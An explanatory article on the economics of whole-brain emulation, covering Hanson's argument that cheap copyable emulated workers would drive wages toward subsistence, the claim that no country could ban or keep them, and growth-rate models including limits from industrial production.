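# Emulated human minds as economic competitors, and whether a country could control or keep them

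## What a brain emulation is, and the argument in outline

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as a computer program. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the technical survey on which most later work builds, describes the aim as a software model accurate enough to behave as that brain would. The model is called an emulation, or an "upload" in older texts, and the economist Robin Hanson shortens the word to "em". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle, judged in May 2026 that this was "likely a few decades away".

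Economists took an interest in brain emulation long before neuroscience was close to making it possible, because a working emulation would be a worker that its owner could copy. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, made the first economic case. Over the next two decades, a political argument developed around it that emulated workers would be too cheap for any country to refuse, and so mobile that none could keep them against their will or their owners'.

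### From a brain to a running program

Making an emulation takes three steps, starting with a scan of the brain. With present methods, technicians preserve the brain chemically after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image each section finely enough to show the synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. Most of the specialists whom Sandberg and Bostrom gathered in Oxford in 2007 expected the scan to need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

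Next, researchers need a model of each type of cell that predicts what signals the cell sends out in response to those it receives, and how the exchange changes the cell. Software then identifies every cell in the scan, assigns it the right model and joins the models along the connections that the scan shows. Finally, a computer runs the joined models together with a robotic or simulated body. Hanson thinks a mind with no connection to the world would probably go crazy.

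None of this requires anyone to know how a brain produces thought. Hanson compares the job to porting software, which means moving a program to a machine it wasn't written for. A programmer who wants to play an old arcade game on a modern computer could watch the game, guess its rules and write a new game that follows them. Or the programmer could write an emulator, a program that makes the new computer respond exactly as the old chip did, and load the original code without ever reading it. Designing artificial intelligence from scratch is like writing the new game, while copying a brain is like writing the emulator, which requires the engineer to understand only the chip. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson reduced the requirement to knowing how each cell type processes signals.

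Sandberg and Bostrom accept that a brain could in principle be emulated without understanding how it works, but add that in practice a project would need some understanding of function to decide which data matter and to test whether the model works. They also concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible unless brains have what they call scale separation, a level of detail below which the finer workings make no difference to behaviour. Computers have such a level, so an emulator can track a chip's ones and zeros and ignore the currents that carry them.

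An emulation also differs from a good imitation because it copies the brain's inner workings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. For an employer, the difference matters in unfamiliar work, where the emulation has all of the person's competence but the imitation has no text to draw on.

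The claims about economic competition depend only on how emulations behave, not on whether they are conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a model able to perform every task in some human job from a model with conscious experience, and they think the first kind needs no strong metaphysical assumptions. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, likewise describes emulations replacing human labour whether or not we credit them with mental states. Consciousness would not affect what a firm would pay for an emulation, though it bears heavily on what anyone would owe to one.

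### Four properties of an emulated worker

An emulation starts with the abilities of the person whose brain it models. It matters economically because it or its owner can do four things that no human worker can.

Copying matters most. Each human surgeon takes decades to raise and train, but an emulation's skills are part of the file, so a firm could train one and run a million copies. Each copy would start with everything the original knew at that moment and then develop separately. All the copies from one original person make up a copy family. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guessed that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. These figures are illustrative, but ordinary software follows a similar pattern, with a high cost for the first version and much lower costs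 for copies.

The same fact makes backups possible, so an emulation that loses its hardware in a fire can resume from its last saved state. Shulman also described saving a worker at the best hour of its best day, starting a fresh copy from that state for every short task, and deleting the copy when the task is done. Because no copy would be tired or distracted, Shulman thought output per unit of computing might rise severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The emulations would have to tolerate being deleted.

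An emulation's speed is also adjustable, since the same model runs faster on faster hardware. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) assumed that cost would rise roughly in proportion to speed, up to perhaps ten million times human pace. Hanson's example is a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four direct subordinates. One emulation running 21 times faster than the rest could do the work of the top 21 managers without the meetings they would hold with each other.

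Finally, an emulation can travel as data. The operator sends the file to a machine in another country and starts it there, which takes about as much work as a large download. That machine must already be in place, with power and cooling, and its owner must be willing to run the emulation. Unlike a human migrant, an emulation could be intercepted on the way by a thief and exploited as a worker. Hanson expected emulations without strong encryption to be wary of moving this way.

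### Why wages fall towards the cost of one more worker

Pay in rich countries stays far above the cost of keeping someone alive, and one large reason is that nobody can manufacture people. When accountants are scarce, their pay rises and more students take up accounting, but this takes years and draws those students away from other trades, so the total number of workers hardly changes.

Suppose that a human accountant earns 40 dollars an hour and that an emulated accountant of equal ability costs 4 dollars an hour to run (both figures are invented). Whoever runs the copy clears 36 dollars an hour, so running another is profitable. Each new copy has to charge less to find clients, but even when the going rate has fallen to 15 dollars, adding a copy is still profitable. The rate stops falling only when it reaches the cost of running one more accountant. Shulman points out that this cost rises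 in the meantime, because everyone who wants copies is bidding for the same computers. Wages fall and hardware rents rise until an emulation earns a subsistence wage, one that just covers its hardware, power and upkeep. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, allows a looser match between wages and running costs, with almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the running cost once emulations of about a thousand people are competing for jobs and engineers have found a similar number of useful adjustments to their minds.

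Hanson argues that the mechanism needs only a few willing people, even if most would refuse to be copied into such a life. One capable accountant who thinks a hard life is worth living can be copied enough times to fill the profession, and accountants who refuse make up a smaller share of it. The mechanism fails if nobody suitable is willing, if those who are willing collude to limit their numbers, or if a government stops the copying.

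Human wages fall with emulation wages, since no firm has a reason to pay a person 40 dollars for work it can buy for 4, and 4 dollars may not feed a person. Yet wages have risen for two centuries while machines took over human jobs. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson describes two opposing effects. Machines substitute for people in the jobs they take, and they complement people in the remaining jobs by making that work more valuable. The mass-produced car, for example, ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of designers and machinists. The complementary effect can dominate for a long time. Emulations would upset the balance because their abilities have the same profile as ours. A loom beats people only at weaving, but an emulation that becomes cheaper than a person in one job is close to being cheaper in nearly all of them, which leaves few jobs for displaced people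 to move into. Hanson allows for some exceptions, such as serving rich customers who insist on a human waiter.

An economy can be very rich even when each worker earns little. The number of workers grows faster than the wage falls, and total output climbs. People who own land, shares or computers do extremely well, while those who own only their ability to work do not.

### The argument as five claims

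The case that a country can neither refuse emulations nor govern them comes down to this chain:

1. Emulations do most work more cheaply than humans.
2. A country that uses emulations outgrows a country that does not.
3. So no country can afford to forbid emulations, or to lose the ones it has.
4. If a government opposes emulations, they or their owners go elsewhere.
5. So no single country can control them.

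The claim about growth applies the wage mechanism to a whole economy. Factories can turn out machines quickly, but growth is limited because a worker with a thousand machines produces little more than a worker with five hundred. If factories can turn out workers as well, that limit disappears. In his 2012 talk, Hanson describes the time world output takes to double shrinking from about fifteen years to a month or less. Taken at face value, doubling every month means output grows about 4,000-fold in a year, compared with about 5 percent when it doubles every fifteen years.

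Shulman argues that a government might regulate emulations within its own jurisdiction, but that the rules would reduce its output. With an economy that doubled in weeks, a less scrupulous rival could soon hold most of the world's economic and military power. Other governments might then drop their rules to keep up, or the leader might impose its own practices on them, by force if necessary. Hanson made the prediction more bluntly in answers to Reddit users, which Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* reproduces. He expected most places to move slowly, with commissions and small trials, and a few to allow emulations without restriction, perhaps through neglect. He predicted that "eventually places allowing ems will win".

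The argument could mean that a country that forbids emulations gives up wealth, which countries do for many reasons. The stronger reading is that the country gives up its independence, and this needs a military premise as well as an economic one. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names three conditions, any of which could in principle stop competitive pressure from determining the outcome: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. The last matters most to a country acting alone, because if a small economy can defend itself cheaply against a vast one, a country that abstains will be relatively poor but still free to abstain.

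The claim that emulations would relocate has the least support in the early texts. Hanson wrote in 1994 that, without a world government or strong agreements between states, uploads "would eventually be developed in some country", so a ban would only delay the transition. His claim is about where emulations would be built, and it doesn't establish that emulations already working in one country would leave. That is a reasonable inference, since they can travel as data, but leaving would also require a host with spare computers and a home government that fails to stop the transfer.

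As for control, Hanson held in 2012 that only "very draconian intervention globally" could prevent the fall in wages. Shulman makes an exception only for a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent rivals and enforce rules worldwide. Both are discussing whether emulations spread through the world. Whether a government can rule the emulations on its own soil is a separate question, and there Shulman is close to the opposite view. A state that staffed its police with copies of one trusted emulation could assign an officer to every resident. So even if every step of the argument holds, it leaves a country little hope of keeping emulations out of the world but establishes much less about its power over those who stay.

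### What the claims assume

The argument first requires that emulations arrive before artificial intelligence of comparable ability. Otherwise, firms will buy the artificial intelligence and have little use for copied people. Hanson's 1994 paper states this condition right after its introduction, in a section titled "If A.I. Is Hard", and *The Age of Em* assumes that other approaches to machine intelligence will be less than halfway to human level when emulations appear.

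Hardware must also be cheap. An emulation that costs 400 dollars an hour to run does not threaten the job of someone who earns 40, however well it works. Wages start to fall only when an emulation costs less to run than a person is paid, which might happen long after the first emulation works in a laboratory.

The argument depends on copying being permitted, or at least not prevented. Hanson's forecasts take lightly regulated competition as their baseline, an assumption that is common in economics and convenient for his argument. *The Age of Em* acknowledges that strong global coordination could restrict copying if governments could manage the surveillance. Without such coordination, the IEEE Spectrum article predicts that the profits from cheap emulations would feed a large black market.

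The remaining assumption is that nothing else holds growth back. More emulated workers need more computers, and computers need metal, research, factories and energy. Holden Karnofsky argues in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that emulations could set off explosive growth without being able to do every job, so long as they can do the jobs that increase the supply of computers. That would solve a shortage of labour in mines, laboratories and power stations, but it would help less with delays that extra workers cannot shorten. If a new power plant or chip factory takes years to finish however many workers are available, the country that welcomes emulations pulls ahead slowly, and for years its neighbours lose little by banning them.

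## 1994: the first economic case

Hanson had spent nine years in artificial intelligence research and had just begun to study economics when he wrote *If Uploads Come First*. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), published with the bioethicist James Hughes, he recalled starting the paper over the Christmas break of 1993, halfway through his first year of graduate school.

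Hanson's contribution was to ask what a copied worker would earn. The idea of a copied mind was older. In the late 1970s the roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, imagined a surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain with computer simulations, about a hundred neurons at a time. The resulting mind could think a thousand times faster, travel to the moon by radio, keep a spare on magnetic tape and exist in two copies, "Or a thousand, if you want." Moravec also expected communities with more machines per person to expand faster than the rest, but he meant machines designed from scratch. Transferring a mind was a way for a person to keep up with them. *Technological Singularity*, by the science-fiction writer Vinge (1993), mentioned copied minds only in passing, but argued that forbidding an advance in automation merely ensures that someone else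 gets it first.

### Why artificial intelligence has to be hard

Hanson supposes that computers as powerful as a brain arrive well before anyone can program them to think like one. He allows that such computers might beat people at many particular tasks and make each person far more productive. But output would still drop a good deal if people stopped working, so human labour keeps its value and most wealth still consists of people's ability to earn. By contrast, owning loyal human-level AI would be more like owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself, and the owner would have little reason to work.

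The condition also means that emulations keep ordinary human motives, because engineers can't redesign a brain they don't understand. Economists can therefore apply ordinary economics to them. Hanson expects the period he describes to end when engineers either build human-level AI on competitive hardware or learn to merge and split minds.

He gives little evidence for the condition. In a footnote he calls it an impression from his years in the field, and adds that many AI researchers disagree. In another footnote, which fits poorly with the example that follows, he suggests that the computers of 1994 might already be good enough for a slow AI that interacted little with the physical world, "say an A.I. contract lawyer". AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so the condition now looks doubtful.

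### The contract lawyer

Hanson asks the reader to imagine an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care either way whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and belongings, and the copy would start without them. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. That depends on whether a contract lawyer's wage, plus interest on any money the copy starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

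The copy doesn't need a gift of hardware. If the expected wage is far enough above the minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan out of its earnings. Hanson then drops the assumption that the lawyer is neutral. She might enjoy the company of her copies, and she would presumably dislike competing with them for work. These feelings only raise or lower the income at which she says yes. In symbols, which Hanson does not use, she agrees to another copy as long as

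w ≥ u + rK + m

where w is the yearly wage, u the cost of power and upkeep, K the price of the hardware, r the interest rate on the loan, and m the least the copy must have left over for its life to seem worthwhile.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year each. An emulation's hardware costs $200,000, or $20,000 a year in interest at 10 percent, and its power and upkeep cost another $10,000 a year. One emulated lawyer, Ana, wants $30,000 a year left over, so she stops agreeing to copies when the wage falls to $60,000. Ben and a few other emulated lawyers will accept $5,000, so they keep making copies until the wage falls to $35,000. If clients want 40,000 lawyers at that price, the profession has quadrupled, nearly everyone in it is a copy of Ben or of someone like him, and most of the original 10,000 are looking for other work. The copies don't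 have to be better lawyers than the people they replace. Hanson later insisted to Hughes that his argument depended on emulations costing much less, not on their being more capable.

The same figures show a weakness in the idea that every copy has consented to its life. A copy of Ana made when the wage was $80,000 still owes its interest when the wage is $35,000, which leaves it $5,000, a sixth of what Ana thought would make its life worthwhile. Hanson's lawyer decides whether to make a copy based on the income she expects, so her consent is only as reliable as her forecast, which she makes while wages are falling very fast.

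Hanson lists reasons why the fall might be slow or incomplete. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so programmers would lose their jobs before janitors did. Members of a large copy family think alike, which is a handicap in creative trades but might help the family build a reputation in contract law. Workers also learn most jobs from colleagues, and at first those colleagues would be humans working at human speed.

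Training is a bigger exception than Hanson suggests. If no emulation knows a trade yet, someone has to pay for the first one to learn it. Hanson expects some copy families to limit their numbers and charge well above running cost to recover the cost of training, as software companies do to recover their investment. A family whose skill nobody else has could keep its wage high for a long time. Wages in a trade therefore fall to the lowest acceptable level only if several rival families have the same skill and similarly modest demands. Hanson's claim that "even a few" willing people would be enough is right only if those few work in the same trade.

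### Which minds multiply

Hanson accepts that few productive people today would work for a subsistence wage. If emulations kept the same mix of values as humans, copying would stop while wages were still fairly comfortable. He thinks the mix would change, because every copy of Ben would be as willing as Ben to live on $5,000.

This kind of selection works on humans too, but slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States whose families had averaged nine children for a century. Over enough generations, such a minority could dominate a population. But human generations take decades, and children often reject their parents' values. Emulations could multiply as fast as factories turn out hardware, and each would start with exactly the values of its original. Lenders would speed this up, since the safest borrowers are capable people who will put up with almost anything.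 Hanson adds that someone might try to change a mind with the equivalent of drugs or torture, repeating the experiment from the same starting point. He does not advocate this, and suspects that ordinary human variety would supply enough willing workers without it.

Hanson expects that selection will at first favour whoever accepts the least. But because copies cost money, the lineages that grow over many rounds of copying are those whose choices earn the highest long-term return on their wealth, whether they spend it on new copies, new skills or rest. People who are reluctant to copy themselves leave small lineages, while those who make copies for their own sake leave large ones for a while, then run short of money for successors and lose ground. Emulations would therefore not become as poor as possible. They would still take holidays that raised their later output by more than the holidays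 cost, but would give up those that were merely pleasant.

The same reasoning applies to risk. Hanson suggests in a footnote that selection favours values roughly logarithmic in the returns to short, independent periods, which means treating each doubling of wealth as about equally good. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every month a lineage can invest in a venture that either triples the money or loses all of it, at even odds. The average return is 50 percent, yet a lineage that invests everything each month has about one chance in a thousand of lasting ten months. A lineage that invests a quarter of its wealth each month multiplies its total by 1.5 in a good month and by 0.75 in a bad one. After one good month and one bad month it is 12.5 percent richer, and no other fraction does better over the long run.

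A large lineage loses little when one copy ends, so a venture may be worth trying even if the copy that attempts it will probably run out of money and lose its hardware. Hanson therefore expects selection to favour people who regard the end of a copy as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

Selection for low wages needs very little time, because the people willing to accept them are already alive. But it takes many rounds of copying under fairly stable conditions to select for long-term return, and that process might barely begin if human-level AI arrived soon after emulation. Hanson answers that even a few calendar years could feel long to the emulations. At 260 times human speed, a figure he uses elsewhere in the paper, four years would feel like about a thousand.

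The result also depends on the rules for copying. Hughes objected that a society could set rules under which other traits multiplied. Whether any government could enforce such rules later became a separate dispute.

### Banning and delaying

Hanson expected that voters who already resented foreign competition for jobs would resent "machine-people" far more, and might demand a ban on emulation or copying. He thought that a national ban would only delay the change, and that even a world government might miss copies hidden with cryptography.

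But Hanson gives no estimate of how long a ban would hold, and a country might think a ban worthwhile if it brought a fifty-year delay. To rule out a ban, he has to show that the delay itself does harm.

Hanson argued that computers would keep getting cheaper during a ban, so emulations would be cheap to copy and fast from the start when they arrived. The change would then be more sudden and more likely to cause military and social upheaval. The outcome would also be less equal. If scanning a new person stayed expensive while copying an existing emulation was cheap, the earliest emulations would build up experience that latecomers couldn't match. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every job. He concluded that research should, if anything, go faster.

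Sandberg's (2014) *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* offers a way to check the claim about suddenness. The model generates 100,000 random scenarios for when computing power, brain scanning and neuroscience will each be good enough. Emulation arrives when the last of them is ready. Sandberg counts how many emulations a million dollars would buy at that moment, because emulations begin to compete with human workers at about a million dollars each. When computing arrives last, a million dollars buys at most one emulation, and emulated animals give society plenty of warning. When scanning or neuroscience arrives last, the most common results are below a thousand emulations, but the highest run into the billions. Late scanning may also mean that a few brains serve as templates for many emulations, the unequal outcome that Hanson feared.

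The effect of a delay therefore depends on which technology it holds back. A ban on uploading would slow the brain science while computers kept improving for other reasons, so Hanson is right about the kind of ban he had in mind. A limit on computing hardware would tend to make the change more gradual. Hanson drew the same distinction in a later blog post, *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*. He most favoured speeding up the modelling of brain cells, favoured speeding up scanning somewhat less, and weakly favoured slowing computing. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) also judge, in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, that emulation looks safer if it comes sooner, while processors are slow.

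These works provide little independent confirmation, since Sandberg contributed to both papers and describes the model's inputs as his own guesses. Computing arrived last in 56 percent of his scenarios, but in only 32 percent when he used different historical data on computing power.

The claim about inequality is weaker because it assumes that scanning stays expensive throughout the delay. If scanning also became cheaper, or if a government used the delay to scan thousands of volunteers before allowing anyone to make copies, a later start could include more people than an early one.

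### Who would gain

The larger objection to a ban is that it gives up wealth. Hanson expects the total value of what people and emulations own, including the emulations' own earning power, to rise even as human wages fall. If the total is larger, some way of dividing it leaves everyone better off. He describes how this might happen without government help. If most people owned shares in the firms that lend to emulations, and a large part of each copy's wage went to repaying its loan, people's income from these shares could rise by more than their wages fell. They could then stop working and still grow richer.

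In the lawyers' case, $20,000 of each $35,000 wage goes to the lender. To replace a salary of $100,000, a displaced lawyer would need to have lent $1 million at 10 percent. Hanson expects interest rates to climb as faster emulations make wealth grow faster. At 100 percent a year, lending $100,000 would be enough. But a lawyer with no savings would receive nothing at any interest rate.

Hanson concedes that people may not own the right assets. They could sell part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund, but the markets for such a trade would have to develop. Tax rules encourage people to put their savings into a house instead. Some who could spread their wealth won't, and will later ask politicians to fix the mistake. He does not discuss the timing of such a trade. A buyer who also expects emulations will pay little for a share of a human's future wages, so this insurance is affordable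 only while most people don't expect emulations.

Korinek and Stiglitz have since stated the condition more strictly, for any technology that replaces workers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2017), they write that everybody gains automatically only in an ideal economy where everyone is perfectly insured against new technologies. Hughes owned mutual funds but was not reassured, because he expected unaccountable elites to decide what happened to people like him. Hanson replied that his scenario was consistent with either wide or narrow ownership of capital. Almost everyone could gain, then, but whether they would depends on who owns what when the change begins and on what governments do about those who own little.

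If voters force politicians to act, Hanson would have them tax emulations and copies and pay the proceeds to the losers. Wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than under a ban. Korinek and Stiglitz support this principle in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. They find that under plausible conditions a government can compensate those who lose from such technology through taxes that do not distort economic choices. Hanson's doubts are political, because governments would have to identify the losers and have often failed to strike bargains that would benefit everyone.

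He also notes that, counted per copy, this would be a tax on the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich. Ben's copies each have $5,000 a year left for themselves. If the government takes $2,000 of that, Ben stops agreeing to new copies until the wage rises to $37,000. Clients then pay the tax through higher wages, and fewer copies are made. A tax on the lenders' profits would fall on different people, but Hanson does not consider one in his brief passage.

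Hughes wanted transfers from rich to poor and thought the principle was clear enough. Hanson answered that it was hard to say who the poor were. A copy might earn very little but belong to a family of millions of copies that was rich as a whole. A human might earn more than any copy and still struggle, because humans cost far more to keep alive.

### Keeping the peace

People who live on loans to emulations need the emulations to keep paying. Hanson compares the fear that emulations might refuse and seize everything else by force with the fear that short people might rise up one night and kill the tall. Many groups could take over a society if they coordinated, but they rarely try. Short people have tall friends, and they can't be sure that another group, such as blond people, won't be killed next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves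 and the society that enslaves them. Hanson would therefore let emulations live and work among humans and use the same institutions for lending and trade. He advises against banishing them to space or the sea, treating them as property, or taxing them especially heavily.

The advice against taxing emulations heavily conflicts with the plan to compensate humans who lose out. The further human wages fall, the more money those people need, and the more reason emulations have to resent the taxes that pay for it.

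Integration may also be harder than the comparison with short and tall people suggests, because those groups live at the same pace. In the same paper, Hanson imagines emulations with bodies 7 millimetres tall that think about 260 times faster than humans. Billions of them might live in one high-rise, under an artificial sun that rises 260 times a day. An hour's wait for a human to reply would feel to them like eleven days. Hanson expects communities that settle on a fast common speed to be more economical, so commercial pressure would separate emulations from humans even if the law did not. Copy families might also find it easier to act together than short people do, though he thinks some would be very loyal and others would fight constantly.

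Hanson saw no clear implications for war between states beyond the speed of the transition and the general dangers of change. Soldiers with recent backups need not fear death, but he regarded this as another form of cheap labour, which does not show whether attack or defence is cheaper, or whether countries can arm faster than their economies grow.

Hanson leaves out the danger that an enemy might steal time on the computers that run the workers. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights over processing time, and more likely to destabilise relations between states if thieves could easily take it. A high-rise that houses billions of workers would also be an obvious target. Hanson does make an exception for the speed of the transition, and that exception is a large one if Shulman is right about how quickly a faster-growing rival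 could gain military power.

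## 1998 to 2010: growth rates and rivalry between nations

Hanson's 1994 paper showed how copying could push wages down, but it left open how much faster an economy of copied workers would grow. The political argument depends on that difference, since a country that bans emulations loses little if its neighbours grow only slightly faster. *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998), which Hanson later revised and renamed *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, offered a first formal model. The model covers both emulations and artificial intelligence, because its equations need only a machine that can take over a person's job. In 2010 Shulman combined fast growth with the idea that some emulations would accept deletion, and drew conclusions about war and power between states.

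### Workers as a kind of capital

Hanson starts from an equation that economists commonly use for a country's output:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output per year, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to one input. If α is 0.25, for example, 1 percent more labour raises output by about a quarter of a percent.

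Hanson then splits labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines that can do human work. People can invest whatever they don't consume in K, M or U. A unit of M or U costs P, the price of computers, which falls every year.

While computers are expensive, ordinary ones earn more than machine workers would, so nobody builds machine workers. All labour is human, and the wage is αY/H, a fixed fraction of output per person. Cheaper computers raise output and therefore wages. Once computers are cheap enough, machine workers become as profitable as ordinary computers, and investors build both. The wage must then match what a computer earns, so it falls along with computer prices, however fast the economy grows.

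The growth rate changes at the same moment. Write a for the yearly improvement in general technology, h for growth in the human population, and p for the rate at which computer prices fall. The steady growth rate g is

before machine workers: g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

with machine workers: g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Labour's exponent α now multiplies the fast fall in computer prices instead of the slow growth of the human population. It also reduces the denominator in the growth-rate formula, because extra output can now buy more workers, who produce more output.

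Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that the population grows by 1.5 percent a year, technology improves by 1 percent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35 percent. The economy then grows by 4.3 percent a year without machine workers, doubling in 16 years, and by 45 percent a year with them, doubling in 18 months.

He calls these figures conservative. If all three exponents are a fifth larger, the doubling time falls below six months, because the denominator of the fraction is then close to zero. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, and people therefore keep a fifth of labour's original exponent, the economy takes 27 months to double.

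The speed-up depends heavily on computers getting cheaper. If their price doesn't fall (p = 0), the formula for an economy with machine workers gives growth of 4.3 percent a year, no faster than Hanson's economy grew without them. This is because Hanson cautiously chose exponents that add up to 0.77, so doubling all workers, computers and factories raises output by only about 70 percent. If the exponents added up to one, doubling everything would double output, and growth could stay fast without any fall in prices.

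Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves with production experience. Lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there is no steady growth rate and growth accelerates without limit. Hanson prefers the steadier version because of this sensitivity. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* bases an objection on the same sensitivity, noting that growth settles down just below a threshold in the assumed returns to capital, while output races to infinity just above it.

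Another version ranks jobs from the smallest human advantage over machines to the largest. Suppose the advantage is three times larger in the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking than in the job a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines could go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years. A government that noticed the change at 25 percent would have about one term of office to respond.

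### Where monthly doubling comes from

Hanson's figure of an economy that doubles every month comes from history, not from the steady-growth model. In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, that farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, and that industry cut it to 15 years. Each switch made growth between 60 and 250 times faster, and Hanson projected that another similar switch would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

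His own ratios imply slower growth. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. An economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, while one that doubles every week grows about 4.5 quadrillion-fold.

Two earlier switches are also a weak basis for a forecast, and Hanson concedes that the older one is speculative. His estimates of when the next switch will come differ. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, expected fast growth in roughly another century and a half. Another of his projections, cited in the growth paper, gave a median date of about 2025 for a doubling time of one to two years, but that date has passed without such a change.

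The magazine article gives three causes for the speed-up. Factories can make workers faster than parents can raise them, computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and a faster-growing economy puts more effort into improving computers. Hanson estimates only the effect of manufacturing workers, which he thinks could double or quadruple growth rates. Quadrupling today's rate would cut the doubling time to just under four years. Cheaper computers and faster innovation would have to speed up growth by another factor of about 45 to cut the doubling time to a month.

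Answering a question after his 2012 talk, Hanson accepted that an economy can grow only as fast as its members can adapt. He said he would have to predict slower growth if emulations couldn't find ways to cope with rapid change.

### The arithmetic of a national lead

Suppose one country lets emulations work freely and its output doubles every month, while the rest of the world bans them and its output doubles every fifteen years. After a year, the rest of the world's output has grown by about 5 percent, while the output of the country with emulations has grown 4,096-fold. Even if that country starts with a thousandth of the rest of the world's output, it overtakes the rest of the world in about ten months, because ten doublings multiply its output by 1,024.

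The table starts from the same thousandth and changes only the doubling time.

| Doubling time with emulations | Growth in one year | Time to overtake the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 10 months |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 5 years |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 11 years |
| 18 months | 1.6-fold | 17 years |

With monthly doubling, other governments get little warning. After six months the small country still produces only about 6 percent as much as the rest, and four months later it produces more than they do. With Hanson's doubling time of 18 months, other governments have most of two decades to copy it, bargain with it or stop it.

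Countries that ban emulations can also repeal their bans. If they then adopt emulations and grow at the same rate as the leader, the gap stops widening on the day of the repeal. A country therefore falls behind by however much its rivals grow during its ban. A six-month delay puts it behind by a factor of 64 if rival economies double every month, but only about 1.4 if they double every year. The claim that every country must accept emulations to keep up is thus much stronger if economies double monthly than if they double yearly.

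The example treats output as a single number that can grow indefinitely. In practice the small country would need a thousand times as many power stations, mines and factories within ten months. It would also need computers for its new workers, and would probably have to get them from the countries it was about to overtake.

### How fast an economy can copy its equipment

Economists and forecasters have since studied these limits for artificial intelligence, and their results also apply to emulations on the question of what happens once labour is no longer scarce. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from the United States government's record of what 402 industries buy from one another. Steelmaking, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery, which is itself made with steel. If robots and computers replace all workers and the economy reinvests everything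 it makes, these records imply a limit on how fast the whole economy can reproduce itself.

Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year with the production methods of 2017. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because there are no workers to staff extra factories. An economy that reinvested half of its output would still double every 20 months.

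Unlike Hanson's model, this calculation does not depend on falling computer prices. It assumes that doubling the number of factories, mines and robots doubles output, whereas Hanson's exponents imply a smaller increase. The two methods still give similar doubling times, neither of them close to a month.

Growth would also start slowly, because robots and machine tools are scarce today. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and another two to double again. A country that adopted emulations would probably go through several years of shortages and heavy investment before its growth reached the full rate.

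Minerals look like a small obstacle, because mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output. Binder estimates in his longer account, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, which barely changes the result. Oil is scarcer, and building a capital stock four times today's would use up most of the world's reserves. An economy that switched to solar or nuclear power would take closer to two years to double.

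Some readers of that account thought the production of advanced chips would hold back growth, because the industry is unusually complex and takes years to expand. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the equipment the economy needs, and that builders can compensate for long lead times by expanding the industry further. His answer is weaker for emulations, because every emulated worker needs chips and might need far more of them than the AI he has in mind. He accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher than he assumes could slow growth a great deal.

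Construction time is the strongest argument against monthly doubling. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and most factories take one to two years. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder shows why delays matter more as growth speeds up. Suppose that equipment produces a times its own value in new equipment each year, and that the new equipment starts work after a delay of τ years. The growth rate g then satisfies

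g = a × e^(−gτ)

If a new machine takes three months to be ready for use, an economy that doubles monthly grows eightfold during that delay. To sustain that pace, existing equipment would have to produce about 66 times its own value a year. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) reports that American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital in a year. Monthly doubling would therefore require equipment more than a hundred times as productive, or much shorter delays. Binder estimates that combining the best methods industry has already used would reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months.

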